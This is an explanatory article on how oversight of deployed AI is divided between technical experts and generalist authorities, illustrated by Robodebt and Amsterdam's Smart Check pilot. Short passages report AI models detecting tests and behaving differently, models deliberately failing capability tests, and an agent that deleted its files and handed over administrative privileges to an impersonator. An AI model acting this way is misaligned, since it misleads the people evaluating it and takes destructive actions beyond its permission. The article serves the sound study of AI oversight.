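# Shared oversight of deployed AI between technical and general authorities

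## Who oversees a deployed AI system, and with what powers

Oversight of a deployed AI system means monitoring it in use and intervening when it does harm or looks likely to. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity in which designated people monitor how the system runs and what it produces, and intervene when professional judgment, agreed criteria or the law call for it. Interventions can range from correcting one output to halting the system and sending it back for retraining. In either case, the overseer needs enough understanding to see that something is wrong and enough control to do something about it.

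In governments and large companies, control of an AI system tends to rest with ministers, councillors, judges and directors, who answer to the public for what it does but seldom know how it works. The engineers and evaluators who know it well seldom have to answer for it. A *technical authority* is a person or body whose say over an AI system rests on expert knowledge of it, such as an evaluator who tests models, an engineering regulator or a chief AI officer. A *general authority* has broad public or corporate responsibility but no special technical knowledge, such as a minister, a city council, a court, a tribunal, a fire chief or a company board. The organisation that uses the system is its *deployer*, and the one that built or sold it is the *provider*. A hospital that buys a scan-reading tool is a deployer, and it may employ nobody who understands how the tool works.

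### The split in an air-traffic control room

Gaube and colleagues described how oversight would work for AI tools in air traffic control. Their completed template sets out the roles clearly, though it is based on knowledge of the field rather than on a particular control room. The software forecasts traffic twenty to thirty minutes ahead, predicts each aircraft's path, warns of collisions and recommends new paths to avoid them.

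If an air traffic control AI recommends a turn that clears one conflict but creates another, the controller responsible for that airspace can accept the advice, alter it, ignore it, or check with the pilot or a supervisor first. If bad advice keeps coming, the controller can temporarily switch off that function and return to manual procedures. Supervisors, who watch several sectors at once, can also disable a malfunctioning tool, and they decide when to activate or deactivate a system. Neither controllers nor supervisors have to know why the software failed, because they can call in technical staff. Safety engineers trace the cause and turn the controllers' complaints into specifications, and developers retrain the model. Changes often have to run in simulation for several weeks without an incident before they enter service. Compliance officers are further removed from daily operations, but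 they can demand evidence, suspend a system, and deal with the outside regulator.

Controllers have long training in air traffic and some in the limits of the tool, which is more than a minister has when a benefits algorithm goes wrong. But their power to stop the tool depends on their knowledge of air traffic, which lets them spot dangerous advice without reading code. It also depends on having a fallback. Aircraft can't stop in mid-air while engineers look into a fault, so many air-traffic organisations keep a basic backup system with just enough function to land everyone. Sharing oversight can also create problems, and Gaube and colleagues list unclear responsibilities between controller and supervisor among the ways the arrangement could fail. When they filled in the same template for a hiring tool, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the problem to the other.

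### The split in public offices

Public offices divide the work less neatly. For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six German officials from six agencies (three federal, two state and one municipal). They asked whether existing oversight could cope with AI agents, which are systems built on language models that use software tools to carry out tasks as well as answering questions.

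The six officials interviewed described units for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility that were separate from the departments running projects. Some of these specialists could veto a project. They got involved at set points, such as the start of a project, the use of a new kind of data or a move from prototype to wider use, and oversight mostly ended once they gave approval. Relations between these units and project teams were often adversarial, and some teams trimmed their plans before submitting them, which the officials called self-censorship. Only one of the six knew of a body in their own organisation with formal authority specifically over AI. The staff who would work with an AI agent every day had heavy workloads and little digital training, and they tended to see supervising an imperfect tool as an extra burden.

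An agent acts far more often than a project changes phase, so approval at set moments will miss most of what the agent does. Schmitz and colleagues conclude that much of the monitoring has to move to the operating departments, with some central oversight kept because working with the technology may sway the judgment of the staff who use it. They advise designers to build each monitoring tool for either technical teams or subject experts, instead of mixing both groups' information on one screen. They also recommend designing live supervision screens with the non-technical officials who will use them, in the language of those officials' duties. Designers should expect old, partly manual systems in which no one can see the whole process, and leave room for a person to take over. The study rests on six interviews, all with people recruited through a course that one of the researchers coordinated,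 so it cannot show how common any of this is, even in Germany. The interviewees did report that projects went better where steering groups brought governance specialists and project staff together.

### The problem of delegation

Political scientists describe representative government as a chain of delegation. Citizens hand decisions to politicians, who hand them to agencies, which now hand some of them to software. At each link, those who delegate have less time and information than those who act for them.

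The general authority depends on technical specialists for the information it needs to check their work. A minister who wants to know whether a model is making mistakes will ask the department's data team, which built or chose the model. If the team has missed a fault, or would rather not report it, it will give a reassuring answer, and the minister has no independent way to tell whether that answer is true.

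In 1984, Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz named two ways legislators oversee agencies. With "police patrols", the overseer inspects constantly, whether or not anyone has complained. With "fire alarms", the overseer gives people harmed by an agency a way to complain, and investigates only when they do. Patrols take a lot of staff, time and expertise. Fire alarms take less, but they alert the overseer only after the harm has happened, and only if the people harmed notice it and know whom to tell.

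In *Computational Environments as Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control*, Mathew's son Colin McCubbins, a privacy engineer at Google, is pessimistic about how both methods would work when the decision-maker is an algorithm. Software does not respond to sanctions or rewards. Patrols need inspectors who can read the code, and even its developers may be unable to explain why a model with very many input variables gave a particular result. An alarm can still reveal a problem, but nobody may know what to fix, so he expects the response to be a yes-or-no decision on whether to use the algorithm at all. He considers this a weakness, though it is perhaps less of one for a general authority, since a council or a court can actually make that kind of decision. He proposes standardising the data, computing and deployment software around the algorithm so that overseers meet fewer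 one-off systems. That would make patrols easier, but people with technical knowledge would have to build and vouch for the standard parts, and overseers would then depend on them.

This dependence is more serious for some systems than for others. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost 2026) compares six cases of AI governance, from sentencing tools to the voluntary commitments of the leading AI companies. COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, is a fairly simple statistical model, but its maker protects it as a trade secret, so the Wisconsin Supreme Court could not check its method. The court let judges go on using the scores but required written warnings about the program's limits and forbade judges to treat a score as decisive. Forced disclosure would have given the court most of the information it lacked. Disclosure achieves less with frontier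 models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, because even full access to a model's internals is not enough to determine what it will do, and recent models can detect a test and behave differently during it.

Across Rost's cases, the power to correct or halt a system held up better than the ability to justify it publicly or to let affected people contest it. If that is right, a general authority loses its ability to follow the reasoning before it loses its ability to stop the system. However, one person made the ratings, and the most capable systems in the sample also have some of the weakest institutions around them, so Rost cannot say whether capability or weak institutions cause the strain on oversight.

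### The case for each side

One argument for leaving decisions to specialists is that only a trained person is likely to notice the signs of faults such as a model losing accuracy as the world changes or misreading a certain kind of input. Another is that generalists have a poor record with technology. In *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy*, Mittelsteadt (2023) presents this case fairly but opposes its conclusion. In a survey he cites, 87 percent of United States government leaders believed that their agencies had significant gaps in AI resources, and half of agencies reported that earlier AI programmes had failed for lack of expertise. Some legislators reached the same conclusion about relying on specialists. Representative Ted Lieu said that lawmakers lacked the knowledge to write the rules and proposed a new agency with technically skilled staff, and a bill in New Jersey would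 have created an artificial intelligence officer for the same reason.

Mittelsteadt, a computer scientist, replies that technologists know much less about the effects of technology on jobs, law or medicine than about the technology itself. His best example is a federal task force on whether the government should supply researchers with computing power. Congress required its twelve leaders to be technical experts. The decision depended largely on an economic question, whether the price of computing keeps newcomers out, but the task force gave that question two paragraphs in a 104-page report that mostly described how to build the service. Mittelsteadt thinks price was mostly not a barrier. Even if he is wrong, the brief treatment suggests that the task force neglected the economics. He was criticizing how policy is made, however, and it does not follow that a generalist should judge whether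 a running system is faulty.

Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, imagines a city that hands traffic, energy, policing and repairs to one optimising system. Investment drifts towards neighbourhoods that already do well. The system sends patrols where most incidents have been recorded, the extra patrols record more incidents, and the system sends more patrols, all without any malfunction. Santoro separates administrative errors, such as poor calibration or badly chosen data, from political ones, in which nobody with a mandate decided how to weigh equity against efficiency or which communities come first. Specialists can find and fix administrative errors, but political errors need to be handled by someone whom residents can vote out.

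He also argues that general authorities get involved too late. Residents take their grievances to elected officials after the results appear, long after the system's design has fixed its priorities. So he wants the political decisions made early. Legislatures would set basic limits, city leaders would turn them into rules for each use, and vendors would have to show in their bids how their systems follow those rules.

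A single setting in an AI system often involves both technical calibration and a value judgement, which makes it hard to divide oversight between engineers and politicians. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, gives the example of a system that blocks card payments when the estimated probability of fraud passes a threshold. A lower threshold stops more fraud but also refuses more payments from honest customers. An engineer can report what each threshold would do but has no special standing to say which result is acceptable, and a board cannot choose well without that report. Disputes over who should decide are therefore often about who gets to describe the options.

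### Overseers who cannot oversee

Both sides assume that somebody is capable of doing the job. Ben Green challenged that assumption in a 2022 study of forty-one policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. According to Laux's summary, Green found that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight functions they are given. They defer to a machine when it is wrong (automation bias), override it when it is right (algorithm aversion), and judge the accuracy of its predictions poorly. More training may not solve this. Green's larger objection is that such policies do harm by legitimising algorithms on the basis of a check that nobody can carry out. Overseers may also take the blame. Perez, in *The Law of Stop* (2026), recalls the phrase "liability sponge" for the person at the end of an automated process who is held responsible without having had control.

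Laux accepts much of this, while noting that researchers still dispute the evidence on bias. He proposes designing institutions on the assumption that overseers will fail. Democracies already do this, he argues, when they put twelve people on a jury, partly because one might be corrupt, and when they limit terms of office because power tempts those who hold it. He calls this institutionalised distrust and draws six principles from it. A body that wants to use an AI system should justify both the system and its human oversight, ideally with experiments showing that the oversight works. Auditors should rotate so that they do not come to depend on the companies they inspect. Groups should make decisions where one person might err or be bribed. No overseer should have unlimited power, people harmed by a decision should be able to appeal, and the public should be able to see how well the oversight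 performs.

These principles sometimes conflict. For example, an auditor who rotates out of a field takes their expertise with them. Laux judges that his principles do more to address bad incentives than missing competence, where the effect of several is uncertain and that of rotation is possibly negative. This limitation matters here because general authorities lack competence. Laux observes that institutions tend to defer to whichever body looks most technically able. His most useful suggestion for this problem, made almost in passing, is to have several oversight bodies of comparable skill that can check one another. A minister without the skill to audit these bodies could still notice when they disagree.

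Perez responds differently to the fallibility of overseers, arguing that some stops should not depend on a person. Certified flight-control systems can already take over from the crew, and an AI system could likewise halt itself before calling someone. Automatic stops avoid relying on a tired or deferential human, but people still have to choose the triggers in advance, and that choice can be political, as it is with the fraud threshold.

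### Six powers, from weakest to strongest

The table lists six powers an authority can hold over a deployed AI system, ranked by how far each lets the authority change what happens without anyone else's agreement.

| Power | What the holder can do | If the holder does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| To be informed | Receive reports of tests, faults and incidents | The system carries on |
| To demand a test | Require fresh evidence from the provider, the deployer or an outside evaluator | The old evidence stands |
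| To escalate | Pass a concern upward or outward, by a set route, to someone with power to act | The concern stays where it arose |
| To postpone | Delay a launch, an expansion or a renewal until the deployer or provider meets a stated condition | The plan goes ahead |
| To approve beforehand | Say yes or no before anyone may use the system | The system stays out of use |
| To suspend | Halt a system already in use, for a time or until its operators meet conditions | The system keeps running |

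Prior approval differs from the other powers in the last column because the authority's inaction counts as refusal. This is a large advantage for an authority short of information. Under every other power, the generalist must first suspect a problem and then act, whereas under prior approval the specialists who want the system must persuade the generalist to allow it. However, approval is usually a single event, and a model or the ways people use it can go wrong long afterwards. Suspension can address those later failures, but by then people rely on the system, and stopping it can do damage, as it would with aircraft in the air.

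Powers can also be combined through *joint sign-off*, which requires both a technical and a general authority to approve, so either can block. A *waiver*, by contrast, is a recorded decision to let a system operate without meeting a normal requirement. Whoever can grant a waiver holds a share of every power it sets aside.

### Perez's four questions about a stop

Even the power to suspend an AI system can be of little use in practice. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, argues that stopping a machine is as much an institutional practice as a technical one. He asks four questions about any arrangement for doing so: what can technically be halted, who may halt it, on what evidence, and whose knowledge counts.

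His clearest example is the red stop button beside an escalator. The hazard is visible, and anyone may press the button without expertise or permission. Yet in February 2026, at a station near Boston, a man fell at the foot of an escalator and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later. Even in this simple case, providing a button that anyone may press did not ensure that someone would press it quickly.

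It is harder to determine what can be halted with AI agents, because one agent may act through several accounts, tools and cloud services, and a stop at one point can leave the rest running. Perez separates the model, which only produces text, from the program that turns the text into actions. He would place the stop at the program because it is ordinary software, and someone can revoke its passwords or cut its connections whatever the model produces.

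The authority to halt an AI system comes from law or internal rules, but drafters often don't specify who holds it. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires a stop button without naming who may order its use. This gap can also let the wrong person take control. In one documented case, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

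A *trigger* is the evidence or event that entitles or obliges an authority to act. Accidents are easy to recognise as triggers, but much AI failure is gradual. A series of steps can end in a violation even though each step is small, looks sensible and would not justify a stop. In one study, however, a simple monitor detected most violations three or four steps before they happened. Researchers have also shown that models can deliberately fail tests of their abilities, so some of the evidence may be unreliable at the source.

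The last question is about *standing*, meaning whose knowledge counts when people request, decide or contest a stop. Standing is different from authority, though the two are easily confused. A council may have full legal power to suspend a system but be unable to judge when to use it, because only the provider's engineers can tell whether the danger is real. A fire chief who has watched a vehicle block an engine may have excellent evidence but no right to have anyone consider it. Every bystander has standing to stop an escalator, but trained operators make the decision in a chemical plant, where an abrupt halt can cause the release it was meant to prevent. Who should have standing over deployed AI is unsettled, and both technical and general authorities have a claim.

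The same four questions apply to restarting a halted system. *Conditional return* means that the system resumes only after its operators have met stated conditions and someone has checked that they did. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found none with a complete account of when operation may resume.

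## Australia's Robodebt scheme: warnings that did not stop it

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that used tax records to reclaim welfare payments from people who appeared to have under-reported their wages. It ran from 2015 to 2019 and covered payments dating back to 2010–11. The Department of Human Services, which paid out benefits, devised and ran the scheme, while a separate Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare law and policy. Jones's opinion article *Fearful and forceless* puts the total at A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against 433,000 people. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government wrongfully recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people. A new government, elected in 2022, set up a royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, under Catherine Holmes. In July 2023 she concluded that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal",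 according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*.

### How averaging created false debts

People on benefits had to report their earnings each fortnight. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in the scheme, describes how the department checked those reports. The department obtained each person's total wages for the tax year from the tax office, divided them by 26, and treated the result as their income in every fortnight. Where that average was higher than the reported figure, it asked the person to prove that they had not under-reported. If they did not, it demanded repayment.

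For example, a student might earn $2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year, then stop work and claim a benefit for the other 13, truthfully reporting no earnings while on it. Her wages for the year come to $26,000, which the system averages to $1,000 a fortnight, including the fortnights when she had no job. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $150 a fortnight (a simplified version of the real income test), an income of $1,000 reduces it by $425. The system therefore calculates an overpayment of $425 for each of the 13 fortnights she was on the benefit, a total debt of $5,525. She owes nothing, but to show it she has to find evidence of what she earned each fortnight, perhaps from several years earlier.

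Cases like hers were common. An expert who reported to the royal commission explained in Austaxpolicy that averaging suits people who earn steadily all year, and that it suits students particularly badly because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. Before Robodebt, officials seldom used averaging, and when they did, they usually had the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the average was realistic.

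Human Services had its own evidence of the problem. In 2014 its staff compared averaged debts with debts worked out by hand, and just over 95 percent of the averaged debts differed. In a 2015 pilot, about 60 percent of recipients did not respond to the department, far more than was assumed in the budget, and under the scheme not responding led to a debt. Staff dropped the written brief on the pilot before it reached the head of the department, though Holmes thought it possible that the head had heard the results orally. In Amsterdam, by contrast, elected officials later ended a welfare-fraud model after its pilot.

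Robodebt was simple automation with no machine learning, and its central step, dividing by 26, was easy to check. Staff had used the same method by hand for a year before the online system went live in July 2016. This makes Robodebt a useful test of general authorities, because the opacity that Rost found in frontier models played no part. The system ran for more than four years even though ministers, tribunals and watchdogs could understand it.

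### Legal advice before launch

The compliance staff who proposed the idea wrote in June 2014 that legislation was no barrier. They relied on a section of the Social Security Act that allowed averaging only in specific circumstances. The two officials behind the proposal were not lawyers. Social Services asked its own lawyers, who advised that year that debts calculated by averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. According to LSJ, a law society's journal, Holmes found no evidence that anyone passed this advice to Human Services at the time.

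The objection reached Human Services in January 2015. Mark Withnell, the manager responsible for the proposal, sent it to two colleagues with the instruction "DO NOT FORWARD". He then removed every mention of averaging and of the need for new legislation from the draft brief for the Social Services minister, Scott Morrison. The version Morrison signed in February did refer to legislative change, but a reader would have struggled to see that averaging was the reason for it.

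The lawyers could only advise, but Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee, which considered the scheme on 25 March 2015, had the power to refuse it in advance. In their proposal, officials assured ministers that the method of assessing income would stay the same and left out the use of averaging, which should have decided the matter. That is how they got the committee to approve the scheme as a savings measure.

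Two inquiries have disagreed about how much of this was Morrison's fault. Holmes found that he had allowed Cabinet to be misled by failing to ask an obvious question about the contradictory legal advice. The anti-corruption commission found in 2026 that he had not engaged in corrupt conduct, and Canberra Daily reported that the commission attributed his failure to notice the misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments. On either account, Morrison did not get a clear answer about the law, even though he had no technical problem to solve.

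### Complaints to the people in charge

Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, saw early on that the process could not gather the information needed to calculate a debt properly. In 2016 she raised this with her supervisor, a help desk, an assistant director and a director, and in January 2017 she wrote to the head of the department, Kathryn Campbell. Holmes found that Campbell did not engage with her concerns. Taylor knew more about how the scheme worked in practice than anyone she wrote to, but she could only pass her concerns upward.

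By then newspapers were reporting many complaints from recipients. On 6 January, Campbell's stand-in over the holidays asked for legal advice on averaging. Human Services had never obtained such advice for the way Robodebt used averaging. Holmes found that Campbell had staff stop work on the request because she feared the advice might show the scheme was unlawful. The anti-corruption commission later cleared Campbell of corrupt conduct.

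Alan Tudge, the minister for Human Services, had real power over the scheme. He had staff add a manual step before the system calculated a debt from averages, and he made the process easier to use. He did not change the averaging itself, partly because he believed Cabinet's decision bound him. Holmes said Tudge could still have investigated and taken the problem to a more senior minister. By July 2017 Tudge knew of at least two people who had died by suicide and whose families named the scheme as a factor. Holmes found that neither these deaths nor others led either department to review the scheme as a whole.

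### Tribunal decisions that stayed private

Recipients could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviewed government decisions. Its members saw the details of individual debts and had the legal skill to judge whether averaging could prove them. In March 2017 one member, Terry Carney, decided that it could not. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* refers to numerous decisions that reached the same conclusion.

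The tribunal could overturn an individual debt but could not order the department to stop using averages for everyone else. Its first-tier social security decisions were not published, and neither department appealed to the second tier, which would have made the case and its reasoning public. The Canberra Times reported Holmes's finding that Human Services "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions" and went on averaging. According to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023), the official who ran the department's internal reviews admitted that she had never read a significant tribunal ruling against the scheme.

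This arrangement gave the department an incentive to lose individual cases without publicity. Each person who appealed could win, but the department then lost only that person's debt. Other recipients had no way to learn that someone in their position had already won, so the complaints that serve as a "fire alarm" in McCubbins and Schwartz's account alerted only the department that had caused the harm.

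### The Ombudsman's 2017 inquiry

The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigates complaints about federal agencies. The office can demand documents, publish findings and recommend changes, but it cannot order an agency to stop. According to its *Ombudsman gives evidence at Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023), the office opened an investigation on 10 January 2017 after receiving many complaints, and asked Human Services for its legal advice.

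At a meeting six days later, Social Services officials did not tell the investigators about the 2014 advice. When the Ombudsman's office asked for legal advice in February, the officials sent the 2014 advice with a new opinion that supported the scheme. Holmes found that the new opinion was wrong and that pressure on the lawyer had influenced it. The officials explained the contradiction by claiming that the 2014 advice concerned an earlier, different proposal, and they withheld the instructions to the lawyer that would have shown this to be false. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in 2026 that one of the officials, deputy secretary Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. Human Services also withheld documents. The New Daily (2023) reported that one investigator told the royal commission she had never seen several emails warning that the scheme might be illegal.

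Deception was only part of the problem. Richard Glenn, the acting Ombudsman, doubted the legal advice even without the missing documents. His office's draft report raised the question of legality, but the final version left it out. Glenn had enough evidence to refer the department to a tribunal, which could have answered the question. He told the royal commission that he should have done so, according to InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023).

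The Ombudsman's published report criticised how the department ran the scheme but did not call averaging unlawful. The anti-corruption commission says the report found that the scheme met legislative requirements, whereas Holmes said it took no position on legality and readers mistook this for approval. According to The Canberra Times, she concluded that the investigation "did more harm than good" because it gave the scheme's supporters a defence against critics. The investigation also affected the scheme's return to full operation. Human Services had paused the online system in January 2017 to fix problems in its rollout, and resumed it after the Ombudsman reported, without anyone having made legality a condition of restarting.

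### Parliament, the Solicitor-General and the Amato case

Parliament could question ministers and hold inquiries, but a Senate committee cannot halt a programme that the government wants to keep. The Senate's Community Affairs Committee took evidence from recipients and published several reports. In one of the later reports, the committee endorsed the description of the scheme as a "massive failure of public administration" (excerpted in *Robodebt* on the law blog barnoldlaw, 2022). That report came out in 2022, more than two years after the scheme had ended.

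A legal opinion and a lawsuit ended the scheme. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, advised that aspects of the averaging process did not comply with the law. In November the government announced that it would no longer raise debts from averages alone. Then, on 27 November, the Federal Court made orders in a case that a recipient named Amato had brought against the Commonwealth. According to a later Ombudsman's report quoted in barnoldlaw (2021), the court declared that averaged tax data could not satisfy a decision-maker that Amato owed a debt.

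The government consented to these orders, so the court did not have to decide a contested case. Its declaration concerned only Amato's debt, but every other debt based on averages alone had the same defect. The court's order was also public, unlike a tribunal member's decision, so the government could no longer lose one case and keep pursuing the other debts.

Australia's financial regulator, APRA (2024), reports that in 2020 the government settled a class action, which The New Daily valued at $1.2 billion, and reduced to zero every debt it had raised wholly or partly through averaging. Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised that June.

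### Whether a generalist could have judged the scheme

The decisive question about Robodebt was whether the Social Security Act let officials infer someone's fortnightly earnings from their annual earnings. Social Services' lawyers, tribunal members and the Solicitor-General all answered it without having to examine any software. A generalist could have stopped the scheme by requesting and reading the department's legal advice. Holmes found that Christian Porter, the minister for Social Services in early 2017, should at least have told his department to produce that advice, and that anyone could see that averages would be wrong for people with irregular incomes.

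Law is also a specialism, and a minister depends on the department's lawyers much as he depends on its data team. By March 2017 the Ombudsman had two conflicting legal opinions. But a general authority can ask a court to settle a legal dispute without first understanding the answer, and there is seldom a comparable body to settle disputes over whether a complex model is safe enough. Nobody with official responsibility for Robodebt took the dispute to court, and the case was eventually brought by a recipient.

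The legal test also worked partly by luck, because Parliament had not passed the new legislation that Social Services had advised the scheme would need. If it had, the student in the example would still have received a false bill for $5,525, and her debt would have been lawful. Passing the law would at least have exposed averaging to public debate, but critics would then have needed the department's comparison of averaged and manually calculated debts to show what was wrong. A generalist could also have easily understood this evidence, but officials kept it to themselves.

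So the main obstacles were that information was missing and that the people who could judge the scheme were not the ones who could stop it.

### Investigations and rules since the scheme ended

Many of the recommendations in the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) address one of these failed routes. The report recommends that proposals to Cabinet state whether they need a change in the law and include any legal advice on the point. Departments should tell senior officials about significant tribunal decisions, and the tribunal's successor should publish them. Department heads should have a statutory duty to help the Ombudsman. For automated decisions, the report recommends a consistent legal framework, plain-language notice to the people affected, a clear path to review, and publication of the rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. It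 also asks the government to consider a body with power to monitor and audit automated systems.

These changes would make it harder to hide a warning, but none would let an outside body suspend a running system. A tribunal or Ombudsman that found a similar scheme would still have to rely on publicity, the courts or the minister to stop it.

The Australian Government accepted all the recommendations, some only in principle. By 2026 it had carried out those on the budget process and on cooperation with the Ombudsman, according to the anti-corruption commission. Progress on automated decisions has been slower. The Attorney-General's Department finished consulting on a legal framework in January 2025 but has given no date for a draft, according to Tin Tức TTXVN's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026), a Vietnamese news report. MP Kate Chaney introduced her own bill in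 September 2026. It would require agencies to tell people when an automated system has made a decision about them, explain the basis for the decision and guarantee a right to review. The House of Representatives had not voted on the bill at the time of the report.

Since September 2024, a federal administrative policy, rather than a statute, has also required agencies to name officials accountable for their use of AI. If an agency's leaders do not want to hear bad news, its accountable official is in much the same position as the Human Services managers were.

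Holding individuals responsible took almost as long as stopping the scheme. Holmes referred six people to the anti-corruption commission. IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won't pursue Robodebt referrals* reported that the commission declined to investigate in June 2024, saying another investigation was unlikely to find significant new evidence. After complaints, the commission's inspector found that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest, and a former judge reconsidered the decision. The investigation that followed found that Withnell, who had misled Social Services, and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, and it cleared the other four. The commission sent neither case to prosecutors because key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal trial.

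An automated tool that sets the level of home care for older Australians has drawn a similar complaint. The Centre for Public Integrity, an independent research body, warned in 2026 that the tool regularly underestimates what people need. The assessors who use it can see when a result is wrong, but the rules do not allow them to change it.

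## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model: a pilot ended by elected officials

Amsterdam piloted a welfare model called Smart Check, and the politician in charge ended the project because of the results. Robodebt also had a pilot, but its results never reached the head of the department in writing. Reporters from MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw later obtained several versions of Smart Check and data on how it had scored real applicants. They tell the story in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), and the calculations are in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

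### What Smart Check was for

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and passes it to investigators if it looks suspicious. Investigators can demand bank records, summon the applicant to city hall or visit the home unannounced. Payments may arrive late during an investigation. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

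The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those cases. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the purpose was more to keep people out of debt than to catch fraudsters, since recipients must repay any benefit they were not entitled to. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

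Officials knew how badly such a project could go. The national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in child-care benefits and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over it in 2021.

The city therefore chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that builds its score largely from the separate effects of each input, so staff can see which inputs raised it. Smart Check used fifteen inputs, including past benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender and nationality, and also postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. Any application that scored above 0.56 went to the enforcement department. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, one employee there would check whether the case merited investigation, a second would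 investigate, and someone from another department would make the final decision.

The model learned from 3,400 past investigations, which created two problems. If caseworkers had treated one group unfairly, the model could learn to do the same. Also, more than half of the training cases had merited investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people.

### Who could advise and who could decide

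The city's data scientists and fraud investigators built the model and tested it for bias. The city also assessed its effects on privacy and human rights. It consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved.

The Participation Council was a body of up to fifteen welfare recipients, advocates and other representatives who could advise the city on welfare matters, whether or not it had asked. The Smart Check team presented the model to them in late 2021 and answered their questions. In March 2022 they formally advised the city to stop the project. According to Openresearch Amsterdam, the city's research site, they thought it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of fraud and objected to the lack of democratic control. They also considered it disproportionate to process everyone's personal data when, by their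 figure, only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. The team removed age and some other inputs but continued the project, because the council could only advise.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who reviewed the city's AI systems as an informal adviser, had the technical knowledge that most of the Participation Council lacked. He also thought the project couldn't be fixed, but he had no power to delay it either.

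The decision belonged to Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, a member of the city's executive who answered to the elected city council. The council could question him and debate whether the project should continue, but its members first heard of Smart Check in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to start. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, said the city was informing the council rather than asking it to vote.

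### Four ways to measure fairness

The city wanted Smart Check to treat different groups equally. Different ways of measuring this can produce opposite results for the same model. The table shows Lighthouse Reports' rounded figures for the first version. The rates are high because about half the people in this data merited investigation, a far larger share than among ordinary applicants.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
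|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of every 100 applicants | 35 | 53 |
| Wrongly flagged, out of every 100 applicants | 14 | 18 |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 40% | 33% |
| Share flagged among people who did not merit investigation | 26% | 44% |

The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by three of these measures, but not by the third one listed. By that measure it was harder on Dutch applicants, because flags against them were more likely to be mistakes. The city chose the second measure, known as the false positive share, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It thought the third measure reflected the model's efficiency more than harm to vulnerable groups.

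A simpler case shows why the city could not satisfy every measure at once. Suppose that in two groups of 100 applicants each, 20 people in the first group and 40 in the second have errors worth investigating. The model finds half of them, 10 in the first group and 20 in the second. If it also wrongly flags 10 people in each group, it is fair by the city's measure. But half the flags in the first group are wrong (10 of 20), compared with a third in the second (10 of 30). To make a flag equally reliable in both groups, the model would have to wrongly flag 20 people in the second group, twice as many as in the first. Whenever groups differ in how often their applications contain errors, equalising one measure will leave another unequal.

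Choosing between the measures is a value judgement, like setting the threshold in Laux's card-fraud example. IJmker later complained that the city had followed many protocols without making a policy decision about what it meant by bias.

### Results before and during the pilot

The team first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. By the city's measure, the model was 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

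The team also measured the caseworkers' own mistakes, which few organisations do before they automate a task. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the team gave some past cases more weight than others in training. Among people who had merited investigation, it gave less weight to those with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one, and it did the reverse among people who had not. The gap between the two nationality groups almost disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. But the team had corrected only for nationality, and the gap between parents and other applicants grew. De Zwart warned that the model might still treat people with particular combinations of traits unfairly, such as women with a migration background, and that such biases would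 be hard to detect.

The live pilot took place in mid-2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. This time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The biases came back, mostly in the opposite direction. The model was now 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others. The reporters also found that it was more likely to wrongly flag people with children, a bias the city had not checked for.

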